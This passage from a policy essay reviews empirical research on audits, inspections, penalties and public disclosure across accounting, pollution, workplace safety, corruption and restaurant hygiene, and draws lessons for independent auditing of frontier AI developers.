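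The PCAOB began inspecting auditors at different times, which let researchers compare their clients. They compared clients of the large US audit firms with foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the board had not yet begun to inspect. For the small firms, they compared clients of auditors inspected early in the first three-year cycle with clients of those inspected later. This second comparison is more convincing because the other parts of the 2002 law mostly took effect at different times from these inspections. It also showed a stronger response to earnings news.

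The study measures what investors believed, which may not match how accurate the accounts were. It also cannot separate the effect of the inspections from that of the new standards and penalties that came with them, and it does not weigh the costs. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges measured the pollution again, whereas PCAOB inspectors examine how an auditor did the work. Critics of the board say its inspections mainly produce more paperwork, and an auditor can keep a complete file and still reach the wrong conclusion.

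Oversight also depends on political support. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but that provision did not get through the Senate. The board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, has since outlined plans to revamp the inspections and a new quality control standard (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). By August 2026 the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

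The same month, the annual inspection reports on the six largest audit firms showed better results (Cohn, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, 2026). The cause could be better audits or gentler inspections. Tracking how often companies later have to correct their accounts would help to tell which.

### The case for letting auditees choose

Supporters of the auditee-pays model can point to several advantages. A company knows its own business and can look for an auditor with the right skills. It can hire one quickly, without waiting for an official to appoint one, and it may be more willing to show confidential material to an auditor it trusts. Auditors also have reputations to protect, because a certificate from an auditor known to be lenient is worth little.

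Skill does matter. In the factory study, each additional training course taken by the best-trained member of an audit team was associated with 0.14 more reported violations. But a brand or a regulator can insist on training as easily as an auditee can. Teams that included somebody who had audited the factory before reported 4 percent fewer violations, even after Short and colleagues controlled for the number of earlier audits, although familiarity with the factory should help auditors find violations. Returning auditors might have been friendlier or kept looking in the same places, or the factory might have fixed the problems those auditors cared about. Managers at auditing companies said that sending the same people back could speed up an audit, so some of the speed may come from less thorough auditing.

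The argument about access is harder to test. In Gujarat, 70 percent of plants with an assigned auditor submitted a report each year, compared with 74 percent of other plants in the first year and 64 percent in the second. Both differences could be chance, so assignment does not seem to have discouraged plants from submitting. But a plant that failed to submit a report risked closure, and sampling gas from a chimney takes little cooperation. An auditor who has to interview staff and read internal records depends much more on the company's cooperation, and may not notice what a reluctant company leaves out. An assigned auditor doing this kind of work would need a legal right of access to replace some of the trust that a company places in an auditor it chose.

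Concern for reputation keeps an auditor honest only if the people choosing the auditor want accuracy. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, where most plants needed only a cheap report for a regulator that barely read it. They expect reputation to work better where a few large firms dominate. New stations have little reputation to lose and urgently need customers, and in New York their pass rates rose several times as steeply with competition as those of established stations.

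The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the model for bond ratings, arguing that ratings paid for by issuers give investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives would. It points out that higher-rated securities defaulted less often even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. That supports the claim that ratings ranked risks in the right order, but the ratings could still have been too generous. If an agency rated every bond one grade too high, the better-rated bonds would still default less often. The study of S&P's switch is about overly generous ratings.

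### Other ways to choose and pay

If a pooled fund, financed by a levy on the industry, pays for audits, an auditee can't withhold the fee after a bad report. But if auditees still choose their auditors, they can hire a different one the next year. Short and Toffel review many studies in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* and conclude that auditors tend to be more lenient when they can sell the auditee other services. An auditor paid by the fund would still have a reason to please an auditee that might hire it as a consultant, so the fund would need a rule against auditors selling other services to auditees.

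Having a regulator or a lottery assign the auditor takes the choice away from the company, but the auditor may be a poor match. If only one of five auditors understands a company's technology, a simple lottery will pick an unsuitable one 80 percent of the time, so the draw should include only qualified auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business.

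Requiring companies to change auditors after a fixed period limits the value of any one client to an auditor, but it is probably too weak on its own. Gujarat had a three-year limit, and false reports were still common, perhaps because a lenient auditor could expect work from other plants. Short and colleagues recommend rotating individual auditors within a firm. That should cost less than changing firms, but the firm would still want to keep the client.

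Another option is to charge the people who rely on the audit, as S&P did before 1974, but their interests can bias it too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which investor-paid ratings were biased towards the positions clients already held. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably judge the ratings for themselves.

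Insurers may be better placed to choose and pay the auditor, because they lose money if they believe a false report and the insured company then causes harm. But none of the studies above tests this model, and an insurer loses money only up to the policy limit. Suppose an audit would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The expected benefit to society is $100 million a year, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million would expect to save only $5 million a year, so it would have little reason to pay for an expensive audit. Companies can also shop for a lenient insurer. Brundage and colleagues note that governments have not yet settled insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from coverage.

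Public auditors have no client to lose, so r × V is zero unless they hope to work for the auditee later. They can still lack staff and expertise, or face pressure from politicians and the industry. Public inspections had already disappointed Gujarat's court. A mixed system, in which private auditors do most of the work and a public body assigns them and backchecks a sample, needs fewer officials than a fully public one and is closest to what the experiment tested.

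Brundage and colleagues want private auditors for frontier AI developers, overseen by a body like the PCAOB. They also propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that would stop developers from shopping for a favorable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They call for urgent work on other payment models. Disclosure would warn readers of a conflict of interest without removing it. They also want the number of auditors to grow quickly. The New York evidence suggests that this growth could make audits more lenient if developers can choose freely among many new firms that need customers, so rules on assignment and backchecks should come before the market expands.

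## When findings carry consequences

An honest audit report changes little if nothing happens to the company afterwards. Suppose complying with a rule would cost a company $400,000. The company is certain to be audited, but the auditor detects a breach only half the time and reports half of the breaches it detects. The regulator then imposes a $1 million fine in 20 percent of reported cases. The expected loss from breaking the rule is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $50,000, so the company breaks it. If the detection rate stays the same but the auditor reports 90 percent of the breaches it detects and the regulator imposes a fine in every reported case, the expected loss rises to $450,000 and the company complies.

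Neither improvement would be enough by itself. The expected loss would be $90,000 with better reporting alone and $250,000 with full enforcement alone. A regulator that changed neither would need a fine of more than $8 million, which a court might refuse to approve and a small company could not pay.

### Why extra inspections barely helped in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 480 of 960 plants in Gujarat and doubled their rate of inspection. The average plant had received about 1.2 inspections the year before. At the plants with extra inspections, the share of pollution readings under the legal limit rose slightly, but the share under various multiples of the limit did not rise significantly. This suggests that the few plants that responded were already close to complying.

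The regulator's files help explain the weak response. In the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sort the regulator's actions into warnings, which cost a plant nothing directly, and punishments, which meant an order to close or the loss of water or electricity. They describe one plant that did nothing after an inspection in September 2008. The regulator ordered it to close the following January, and 16 days later it installed pollution control equipment. It ignored two more inspections that winter, then changed its production process eight days after a second closure order in May. The regulator let it reopen in June. This is a single case, but the plant evidently responded much more to closure orders than to inspections.

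At plants without extra inspections, the regulator took no further action at 83 percent of the points where it could have acted. A regression in the supplement implies that it took no action about 80 percent of the time when a plant's latest reading was between one and two times the limit, and about 70 percent of the time when the reading was more than five times the limit. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which inspections were part of the experiment, and they treated similar findings alike in both groups of plants.

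For a moderately dirty plant, then, an extra inspection raised p, the chance of an audit, but left s, the expected loss after a report, close to zero. If closure would cost such a plant $100,000 and follows one finding in a hundred, a second visit each year adds at most $1,000 to the expected loss. The dirtiest plants stood to lose more after a report, but the regulator was already visiting them often. Many of the randomly assigned extra inspections therefore went to plants that the regulator was unlikely to punish, which may explain the estimated threefold advantage of inspections the regulator chose itself.

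A regulator whose main penalty is closure will tend to forgive small breaches, because closing a plant over a small excess seems disproportionate. In slides for the research organization IGC (2023), two of the researchers describe India's large, infrequent penalties as part of a costly system that does little to make plants cut pollution. Fines that grow with the size of the breach would give the regulator a penalty it could impose on the moderately dirty plants.

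Targeting can still improve a lot. Duflo and colleagues found that even the Gujarat regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a US federal program that assigned some workplace inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent. Using machine learning, Johnson and colleagues estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well, which is useful because injuries are easier to predict than the effect of an inspection.

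A regulator could audit every frontier AI developer each year because there are so few of them. It would still have to choose which models, security systems and safety claims to examine closely at each company, and the argument for looking where problems are likely applies to that choice too. Some random checks would still be useful, because an auditor that looks only where it expects problems will not learn when its expectations are wrong.

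### Workplace inspections with and without penalties

The 9.4 percent drop in injuries after random inspections in California seemed to last at least five years, the longest period Levine and colleagues studied. They found no sign that the inspections reduced jobs or wages. Of the inspected firms, 4.4 percent went out of business, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. All the firms had a single plant and worked in hazardous industries, so the results may not apply to large companies.

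The experiment assigned inspections at random but not penalties, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from fines. Levine suggests that firms may have fixed the violations inspectors found, learned from what inspectors told them, or become more aware of safety.

*A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) compares inspections that led to a penalty with those that did not. The inspections were carried out by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, and the data were workers' compensation records from Pennsylvania manufacturing firms between 1998 and 2005. Inspections with penalties reduced injuries by an average of 19 to 24 percent a year for two years. Inspections without penalties had no such effect, and neither did inspections of firms with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

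Some of the difference between inspections with and without fines may reflect the hazards that inspectors found rather than the fines. Inspectors fine firms where they find violations, and a firm with no violations has less to fix. A better test would take firms with similar violations and decide by lottery which to fine, though a regulator might find that hard to defend.

The effect of penalties has also varied widely over time. *The Declining Effects of Osha Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998* (Gray and Mendeloff, 2005) estimated that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries involving lost workdays by 19 percent in 1979–85, 11 percent in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1 percent in 1992–98. Gray and Mendeloff could not fully explain the decline, which appeared in nearly every type of plant. The later Pennsylvania figures suggest that the effect recovered. A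 regulator therefore cannot assume that fining a company over a finding will reduce injuries by a particular amount.

The size of the fine relative to what managers expected may be part of the explanation. Mendeloff and Gray, in *Inside the Black Box* (2005), point out that an inspection may make a firm expect more inspections. Whether it also makes the firm expect larger penalties, they argue, probably depends on how the penalty it received compares with the one it had feared. A manager who feared a ruinous fine and got a small one learns that a breach costs less than expected. On this view, a token penalty could weaken deterrence, although it might still remind managers of their duties or draw their attention to safety.

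### Certain audits of village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested what happens when an audit becomes certain but serious punishment stays rare. He studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface dirt roads with money from a national program. Before construction began, he told a randomly chosen group of them that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their project. Villages normally had about a 4 percent chance of being audited.

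To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the villages had used. They also checked prices with local suppliers and asked villagers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. He also had test roads built to measure how much material is normally lost in honest construction. Missing spending fell from 27.7 percent to 19.2 percent, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, so the certainty of an audit eliminated a little under a third of it.

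Officials still could not account for almost a fifth of the money, even though they knew an audit was coming. Olken found that villages with worse administrative scores from the auditors also had more money missing according to the engineers, which suggests that the auditors were neither incompetent nor corrupt. But they had difficulty proving theft. They reported at least one problem in 90 percent of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as missing receipts or breaches of the rules for choosing suppliers. A missing receipt for 300 sacks of cement is suspicious, but it does not prove that anyone stole the cement, and prosecutions of village officials were rare.

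The main threats were losing an election and being embarrassed at a village meeting, where auditors read their findings aloud. Missing spending fell to about 6 percent in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years, much lower than the average for audited villages. This suggests that audits and penalties reinforce each other, as the multiplication in the deterrence inequality predicts. But Olken did not randomize the timing of elections, so villages with an election approaching may have differed in other ways.

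Audited officials also seem to have profited by giving jobs to relatives, since the auditors checked accounts and construction but not hiring. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to work on the road, and relatives of the project head 14 points more likely. Overall, only 30 percent of households had a paid worker on the project. Olken thinks nepotism is a likelier explanation than officials trusting their relatives to do better work, though he does not consider the matter settled. People with many other social ties in the village did not get more jobs when an audit was coming, as they might have if officials were choosing workers they trusted.

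He also tried to get villagers to monitor the projects. Inviting them to the meetings where officials accounted for the money raised attendance by about 40 percent but had little average effect on the amount missing. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalyzed the data and found that villagers' participation substantially reduced missing money where no audit was due, but had no effect where one was. If people stop watching because they expect an official auditor to do it, a new audit adds less than its findings suggest.

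### Legal and electoral costs in Brazil

Brazil's audits of local government had stronger legal consequences. Starting in 2003, the federal comptroller's office chose municipalities by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to check how it had spent federal money. The office published the reports online and sent them to prosecutors, the federal police and the local courts. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been audited before with others being audited for the first time. Auditors found 8 percent less corruption in the previously audited municipalities.

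The figure is smaller than Olken's, but it measures only the effect of having been audited. Every municipality in the Brazilian study was already subject to the program and had the same chance of selection as others in its state, so the 8 percent excludes any deterrent effect the program had on all of them. Unaudited municipalities also reacted to audits nearby. In places with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbor reduced corruption by 7.5 percent, while places without local media showed no such response.

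Avis and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that directly measured the effect of the threat of an audit. In 2009 the comptroller's office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing processes involving waste or corruption fell by about a fifth.

A mayor might fear an audit because it could lead to lost votes or to prosecution. To separate these two effects, Avis and colleagues built a model around Brazil's limit of two consecutive terms. Mayors in their second term cannot run for re-election, so they have only prosecution to fear. The model also accounts for voters replacing corrupt mayors with more honest ones. Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72 percent of the reduction in corruption.

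That percentage depends on the model's assumptions about how mayors weigh money, elections and prosecution, but simpler comparisons in the same study also support the emphasis on courts. A past audit made a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction for corruption 20 percent more likely, which amounts to roughly 30 extra legal actions on a base of 140. The increase was concentrated in municipalities that were the seat of a judicial district, where it reached 35 percent.

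In the model's simulations, raising legal costs by 10 percent reduces corruption by about 9.8 percent. Raising the chance of an audit by 10 percent reduces it by 14.6 percent among first-term mayors and 9.3 percent among second-term mayors, who face only the legal costs. More audits are therefore worthwhile in Brazil, where somebody acts on the findings. In Gujarat, where the regulator usually did not act, doubling inspections achieved little.

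Officials in Brazil and Indonesia seem to have responded to whichever penalty they had reason to expect, so the two results do not conflict over whether courts or voters matter more. Brazilian mayors faced prosecution, but prosecutors rarely pursued Indonesian village officials, for whom an approaching election was one of the few things that could lead to a penalty after an audit.

Brazilian auditors also recorded mismanagement, such as incomplete paperwork or poor storage of food and medical equipment, but a past audit had no detectable effect on it. This suggests that officials were responding to the threat of punishment, because if the audits had worked mainly by teaching them the rules, mismanagement should have declined at least as much as corruption. Avis and colleagues found no support for the idea that mayors had merely learned to hide corruption better.

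### Raising the penalty for repeat offenders

A regulator can make a threat credible without imposing large fines on everyone by increasing the penalty each time a company fails to fix a problem. Suppose ten plants each break a pollution rule because of a fault that will cause another breach next year unless the plant spends $100,000 on repairs. With a flat fine of $110,000 per breach, each plant pays once, then makes the repair, and the regulator collects $1.1 million. If the regulator instead warns each plant after the first breach and fines it $110,000 for a second, every plant still makes the repair and nobody pays a fine. Avoiding unnecessary fines is useful because companies contest them and officials may hesitate to impose them.

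The US Environmental Protection Agency uses this approach for air pollution. It classes plants with serious or repeated violations as high-priority violators, which brings more scrutiny and larger fines. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, modeled how plants decide when to invest in pollution control. They estimated that without escalation, the same total fines would leave pollution damage 164 percent higher, and keeping damage at its current level would require fines 519 percent higher.

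These are simulations, since the agency did not abolish escalation. But they quantify the long-run threat in Harrington's 1988 model.

Escalation has a weakness where the first breach can be a catastrophe, because a plant operator who expects only a warning for a first breach has little reason to prevent it. A regulator would then have to escalate over smaller, earlier failures, such as a skipped safety test, and reserve a heavy penalty for the first serious breach.

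### The case for cooperation

Some scholars and regulators think inspectors should begin with advice and persuasion and penalize only companies that do not respond. This approach, called responsive regulation, resembles escalating fines, but its supporters expect many companies to comply without being punished, because they want to do the right thing or did not know about the problem. They also worry that early punishment will make such companies defensive.

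The California results give some support to the idea that companies overlook problems they would gain from fixing. Levine estimated that each random inspection saved an employer and its insurer between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years by preventing injuries. Most of this total is indirect costs such as lost production, which he inferred from a survey of business executives, so the figure is rough. But if the savings exceeded the cost of the improvements, the firms had probably paid too little attention to safety, rather than calculated that risking a fine was cheaper. A visit with advice might then have been enough to prompt the improvements.

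Small firms seem most likely to benefit from help because they seldom employ a safety specialist. *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, recommends that OSHA keep offering consultation to small and medium-sized firms. The Pennsylvania finding that penalties had no effect at firms with fewer than 20 employees is consistent with this recommendation, but it does not show that consultation would work better.

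Better questions from inspectors may also help more than larger fines. The research organization RAND studied a California rule that requires employers to have an injury prevention program. According to the trade magazine ISHN, RAND concluded that higher penalties could improve compliance, but that inspectors might achieve more by assessing the programs in depth and asking why the programs had failed to prevent the violations they found.

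Advice has a poor record where compliance is costly and other people suffer the harm. Shortly before the final pollution measurements in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues arranged for some plants to receive a letter reminding them of the emission limits. The letter had no significant effect on pollution or compliance. It may have come too late for plants to install new equipment, but most presumably knew the limits already, and a reminder didn't make the limits cheaper to meet.

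Harsh penalties can also lead companies to hide problems, and the extra jobs for relatives in Indonesia show how conduct may shift to places auditors do not look. But penalties for hiding problems can lead companies to report them. In the late 1980s, OSHA imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for keeping poor injury records. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, which Levine and colleagues attribute to better records. Because enforcement can change how fully companies record injuries, their own study used workers' compensation data instead of the logs that inspectors check.

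A company should therefore lose much more by concealing a problem than by reporting it promptly and fixing it. This matters especially when the company does most of the testing itself, as frontier AI developers do. If a developer faces the same penalty whether it reports a dangerous flaw or an auditor discovers it later, the developer has a reason not to look for such flaws.

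## Publishing the results

Fines require a regulator willing to impose them. If audit results are public, other people can also penalize a company for a bad result. Publication can therefore raise s, the company's expected loss after a report, even where the regulator does little, but only if the results reach people who can act on them.

### Who has to react

Customers can leave a company after a bad result is published, but only if they see the result before they choose, understand it, and have a better alternative. A diner who sees a poor hygiene grade in a restaurant's window can eat elsewhere, but a patient in an ambulance can't compare hospitals. Business customers may pay more attention than shoppers do. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Starbucks dropped a flavoring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicized widespread safety violations there.

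Workers can quit, ask for more pay or press for repairs if they have other job offers or a union. Investors can sell their shares but have little reason to unless the finding threatens profits. A leak that harms a factory's neighbors but costs the company nothing may not affect its share price.

Companies that hear about a competitor's trouble and believe the same thing could happen to them can fix the problem before an auditor arrives. Fear of embarrassment may also motivate managers, and it requires only an audience whose opinion they care about. A former head of OSHA recalled company lawyers saying that their clients worried more about appearing in one of the agency's press releases than about the fine.

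Publicity can also put pressure on the regulator. An agency that has ignored a violation for years may act once voters, reporters or senior officials start asking about it, but only if the agency is accountable to someone.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in three regions). Each release named the employer, described the violations, and went to local newspapers and the trade press. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied how other facilities near the fined companies responded, comparing cases just above the threshold with cases just below it. OSHA had not announced the threshold, so employers had no reason to negotiate a fine to just below it, and the data show no bunching of fines on either side.

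The offices did not follow the rule strictly. In a draft of the study, Johnson (2017) estimated that crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by 26 percentage points. Inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at other facilities in the same sector within 5 kilometers if the fine had been just above the threshold. If the extra press releases caused the whole difference, each release prevented about 1.7 violations per later inspection (0.45 / 0.26), a 73 percent reduction from the comparison group's average of 2.36.

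The improvement lasted at least three years but did not extend to facilities in other sectors. Serious accidents also seem to have become rarer. OSHA opened 47 percent fewer inspections in response to a death or the hospitalization of three or more workers at facilities near companies fined just above the threshold. But crossing the threshold led to a press release in only about a quarter of these cases. To explain the whole drop, each release would have had to prevent nearly twice as many accidents as a typical group of neighboring facilities had, so the true effect on accidents is probably smaller.

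The study's best-known figure is that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release. Johnson explains the calculation in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020). OSHA inspects about 311 facilities in the same industry within 50 kilometers over three years, and a release reduces violations at those facilities by about 30 percent. Other research found that inspecting a facility reduces later violations there by 48 percent. With these rounded numbers, 311 × 0.30 / 0.48 gives 194, close to the published 210.

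The result depends heavily on the inputs. The 2017 draft counted only the 20 or so inspections within 5 kilometers and arrived at "at least 40". It also cited a range of 28 to 48 percent for the effect of an inspection, and the low end would raise the 194 to more than 330. The comparison omits any effect an inspection has on neighbors who hear of it without a press release. OSHA must inspect and fine a company before it can issue a release, so publicity can increase the effect of inspections but cannot replace them. The agency had less to publicize in 2025, when it carried out 20 percent fewer inspections and issued 42 percent fewer fines for severe violations (Insurance Journal, *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines*, 2026). It also stopped issuing releases that January (Humber, *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price*, 2025), although its *News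 Releases* page shows it naming violators again by August 2026.

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before 2009, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety to credit a press release with improving it. The cutoff design largely addresses this objection because it comes close to random assignment. Foulke also fairly criticized the $40,000 rule, under which a company with a hundred small violations would escape publicity while one with a single large fine would not.

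### Why the neighbors improved

Johnson tested several explanations. Managers improved at least as much on other rules as on the hazards the releases described, which is evidence against the explanation that they used the releases to learn which rules OSHA was enforcing. The publicized facilities also seem to have improved more than facilities with nearly the same fine and no release, though this comparison used few cases. Managers at both groups of facilities already knew about OSHA's enforcement, so the publicity itself must have added something.

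The best evidence concerns workers. A press release led to about 3.9 fewer violations per inspection at neighboring facilities where unions were strong, but had no detectable effect where they were weak. Comparing states with and without right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by letting workers opt out of paying dues, gave almost the same result. Non-union facilities in strongly unionized areas also improved, perhaps because their managers wanted to give workers no reason to form a union.

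A reduction of 3.9 violations is larger than the comparison facilities' overall average of 2.36, so its exact size is doubtful. Unions also weren't assigned to places at random, and strongly unionized areas differ from others in politics and industry. Still, research on tips from workers shows the same pattern. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied 554 releases and found that tips to OSHA about nearby facilities in the same industry rose by about 15 percent. The increase was concentrated in states with high union membership and appeared only when a news outlet had covered the release.

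The tips led to more inspections and more detected violations, so publicity can raise the chance of an audit as well as the loss that follows one. But the tips are unlikely to be the main reason the neighbors improved, because the increase in tips disappeared after about six months, while compliance stayed higher for three years.

### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

For many years, restaurant hygiene grades were the favorite example of successful disclosure. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade from their latest inspection, and the rule took effect in January 1998.

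Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurants' inspection scores rose by about 5 percent after letter grades were introduced. Restaurants with an A earned 5 percent more revenue than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue before the grades. Since inspectors might just have become more generous, Jin and Leslie also examined hospital records. Admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent relative to the rest of California and to other digestive disorders.

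Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world then adopted grading. Officials or commentators cited the finding about illness, which nobody had re-examined, in 61 percent of the adoption debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified for *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*.

Ho and colleagues reproduced the 20 percent fall using the original years, 1995 to 1999, then extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009. The longer record shows that admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994, during one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. The outbreak hit Southern California much harder than the north and then faded. If a county normally has 40 admissions a month and has 50 during an outbreak, admissions fall by 20 percent when the outbreak ends. If they stay level in the rest of the state, the whole drop will look like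 the effect of whatever policy the county introduced at the time in a difference-in-differences comparison.

To test this explanation, Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its restaurant grading, and found nearly the same "effect" there. They also found a flaw in the statistical model, which required foodborne and other digestive illnesses to follow the same trend over time in the comparison area but not in Los Angeles. When they removed that requirement and compared Los Angeles with its Southern California neighbors, the estimated effect dropped to roughly zero.

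The correction did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue. Diners may have preferred restaurants with an A, and some kitchens may have become cleaner, but not enough to keep people out of the hospital. The correction removed the evidence that grades prevent illness without proving that they don't.

### A randomized test in King County

The health department of Seattle and King County introduced restaurant ratings in 2017 and agreed to randomize the order in which four areas of the county received them. Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020) report the results in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*. They drew the boundaries so that the four areas had similar histories of foodborne illness. They also sent a separate team, which gave no ratings and filed no inspection reports, to observe food handling in restaurants over 18 months.

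The ratings had no appreciable effect on foodborne illness, hospital admissions or food handling. With only four areas, the trial could have missed a small benefit. But the team observed food handling directly, so that result doesn't depend on rare outbreaks.

The county had also tried hard to make its ratings reliable. It based them on several unannounced inspections instead of one, counted only the most serious violations, and adjusted for how strict inspectors were in different areas. Most grading systems lack these protections. Ho had earlier found that New York's inspectors varied so much that its grades were unreliable. If an A requires 90 points, a restaurant that deserves 91 gets a B from an inspector who is two points stricter than average. King County had reduced such differences before the launch by sending random pairs of inspectors to score the same restaurants independently.

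Even so, the ratings may have made inspectors less likely to cite critical violations for the same kitchen practices. Inspectors can easily slip into this kind of grade inflation when a bad mark will hang in a restaurant's window for months. In the deterrence inequality, publication raises s but lowers t, the chance of a truthful report. A county that judged its program by the published ratings alone would mistake grade inflation for better kitchen practices.

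Public complaints about food poisoning may have increased, as tips to OSHA did, but they are rarely proof that a particular restaurant made someone ill. Of 3,280 complaints in King County between 2011 and 2016, laboratories traced only 21 to a restaurant. Diners seldom know which meal made them ill, so they have little chance to learn whether a grade reflects the risk of illness, and a restaurant can keep its customers after harming some of them.

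### When complaints about pollution are public

China's environment ministry automatically records hourly emissions at 24,620 large polluting plants and puts the data online. More than a third of these plants still broke the emissions limits in 2019, so publishing the data had not been enough. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) tested whether complaints based on the data would help. For eight months, volunteers complained about violations at randomly chosen plants. They complained privately to the regulator or the company about some plants, and publicly on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, about others.

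Public complaints reduced plants' later violations by more than 60 percent compared with plants that received no complaint. Private complaints with essentially the same wording reduced them by about 25 percent. Public complaints also cut the sulfur dioxide concentration in emissions by 12.2 percent. The regulator already had the emissions data in every case, so the difference came from other people being able to see the complaint.

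A further test shows that regulators were responding to the attention. Buntaine and colleagues added ten likes and shares to randomly chosen posts, which would otherwise have received fewer than one on average. This made regulators nearly 65 percent more likely to investigate on site. They did not seem to neglect other plants as a result, because plants without complaints had no more violations in cities where nearly all the other plants were in the program than in cities where fewer were.

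Local officials in China worry about unrest, and Buntaine and colleagues suggest that public complaints shifted these officials' attention from economic growth to preventing unrest. Regulators elsewhere may be less sensitive to a post with a dozen likes. Even so, the difference in effect between public and private complaints is the most direct evidence available on whether an audit finding should go to the regulator alone.

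Publishing information about the regulator can help too. *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* (Liu, Buntaine and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run with an environmental organization that scored 50 city governments on how much of the required pollution information they disclosed. The organization published the scores of 25 cities, chosen at random within matched pairs, and kept the rest secret. Cities with published scores then conducted about 90 percent more inspections than the others, and their heavily polluting firms had 37 percent fewer violations. Air pollution in those cities was 8 to 10 percent lower over five years.

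These effects are surprisingly large given that the ratings raised disclosure by only about seven points on a 100-point scale. Some of the improvement may have come from officials knowing that somebody was watching rather than from the information they released. Liu and colleagues had also picked cities they thought likely to respond. They expect such ratings to work where the public and higher levels of government want to hold local officials to account.

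A trial in the Indian state of Maharashtra could show how much publicity adds to the effect of telling a plant its own results. The state's regulator gives plants a star rating based on their emissions. In the first phase, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Clearing the Air* (2017), 79 plants would have their rating published, 40 would receive theirs privately and 79 would get none. But J-PAL's *Increasing the Transparency of Environmental Regulation in India* still lists the results as forthcoming.

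### The costs of publicity

Publishing a score gives the auditee a reason to raise it by any available means. Ho and colleagues cite research on report cards for heart surgery, which concluded that the cards left patients worse off overall because of patient selection. A hospital can lower its death rate more quickly by turning away the sickest patients than by operating better.

Where companies choose their auditors, publicity also makes an unfavorable report more damaging to the client, who is then more likely to replace the auditor. The auditor therefore has more to lose by reporting honestly, unless publication also helps outsiders catch false reports. A company can avoid this conflict with its auditor by ordering a narrower audit. If an auditor examines two of a company's ten safety procedures and finds both in order, the headline "Audit finds no problems" is accurate but misleading.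 Any published result should therefore list what the auditor examined and what the company refused to show.

Employees may tell an auditor less if they expect their words to be published, and managers may stop writing down their doubts. This would lower d, the chance that the audit detects a problem. Some findings are also harmful to publish. A description of an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers, and details of a manufacturing process would help competitors.

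Sending the full report to a regulator and a summary to the public reduces most of these drawbacks, because the regulator sees the evidence without it reaching attackers and competitors. But the Chinese experiment suggests that a well-informed regulator may still do little unless outsiders can see whether it acts. The summary should therefore name the standard, the scope of the audit, each serious breach and the deadline for fixing it, and the regulator should later publish whether the company met the deadline. Security flaws can be left out until the company has fixed them. The auditor or the regulator should write the summary, because a company that edits its own will be tempted to cut embarrassing findings along with the secret ones. Redacted evaluations of AI models carry the same risk. None of the studies above tested this arrangement as a whole, so the case for it rests on evidence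 about its parts.

### Naming violations or grading everyone

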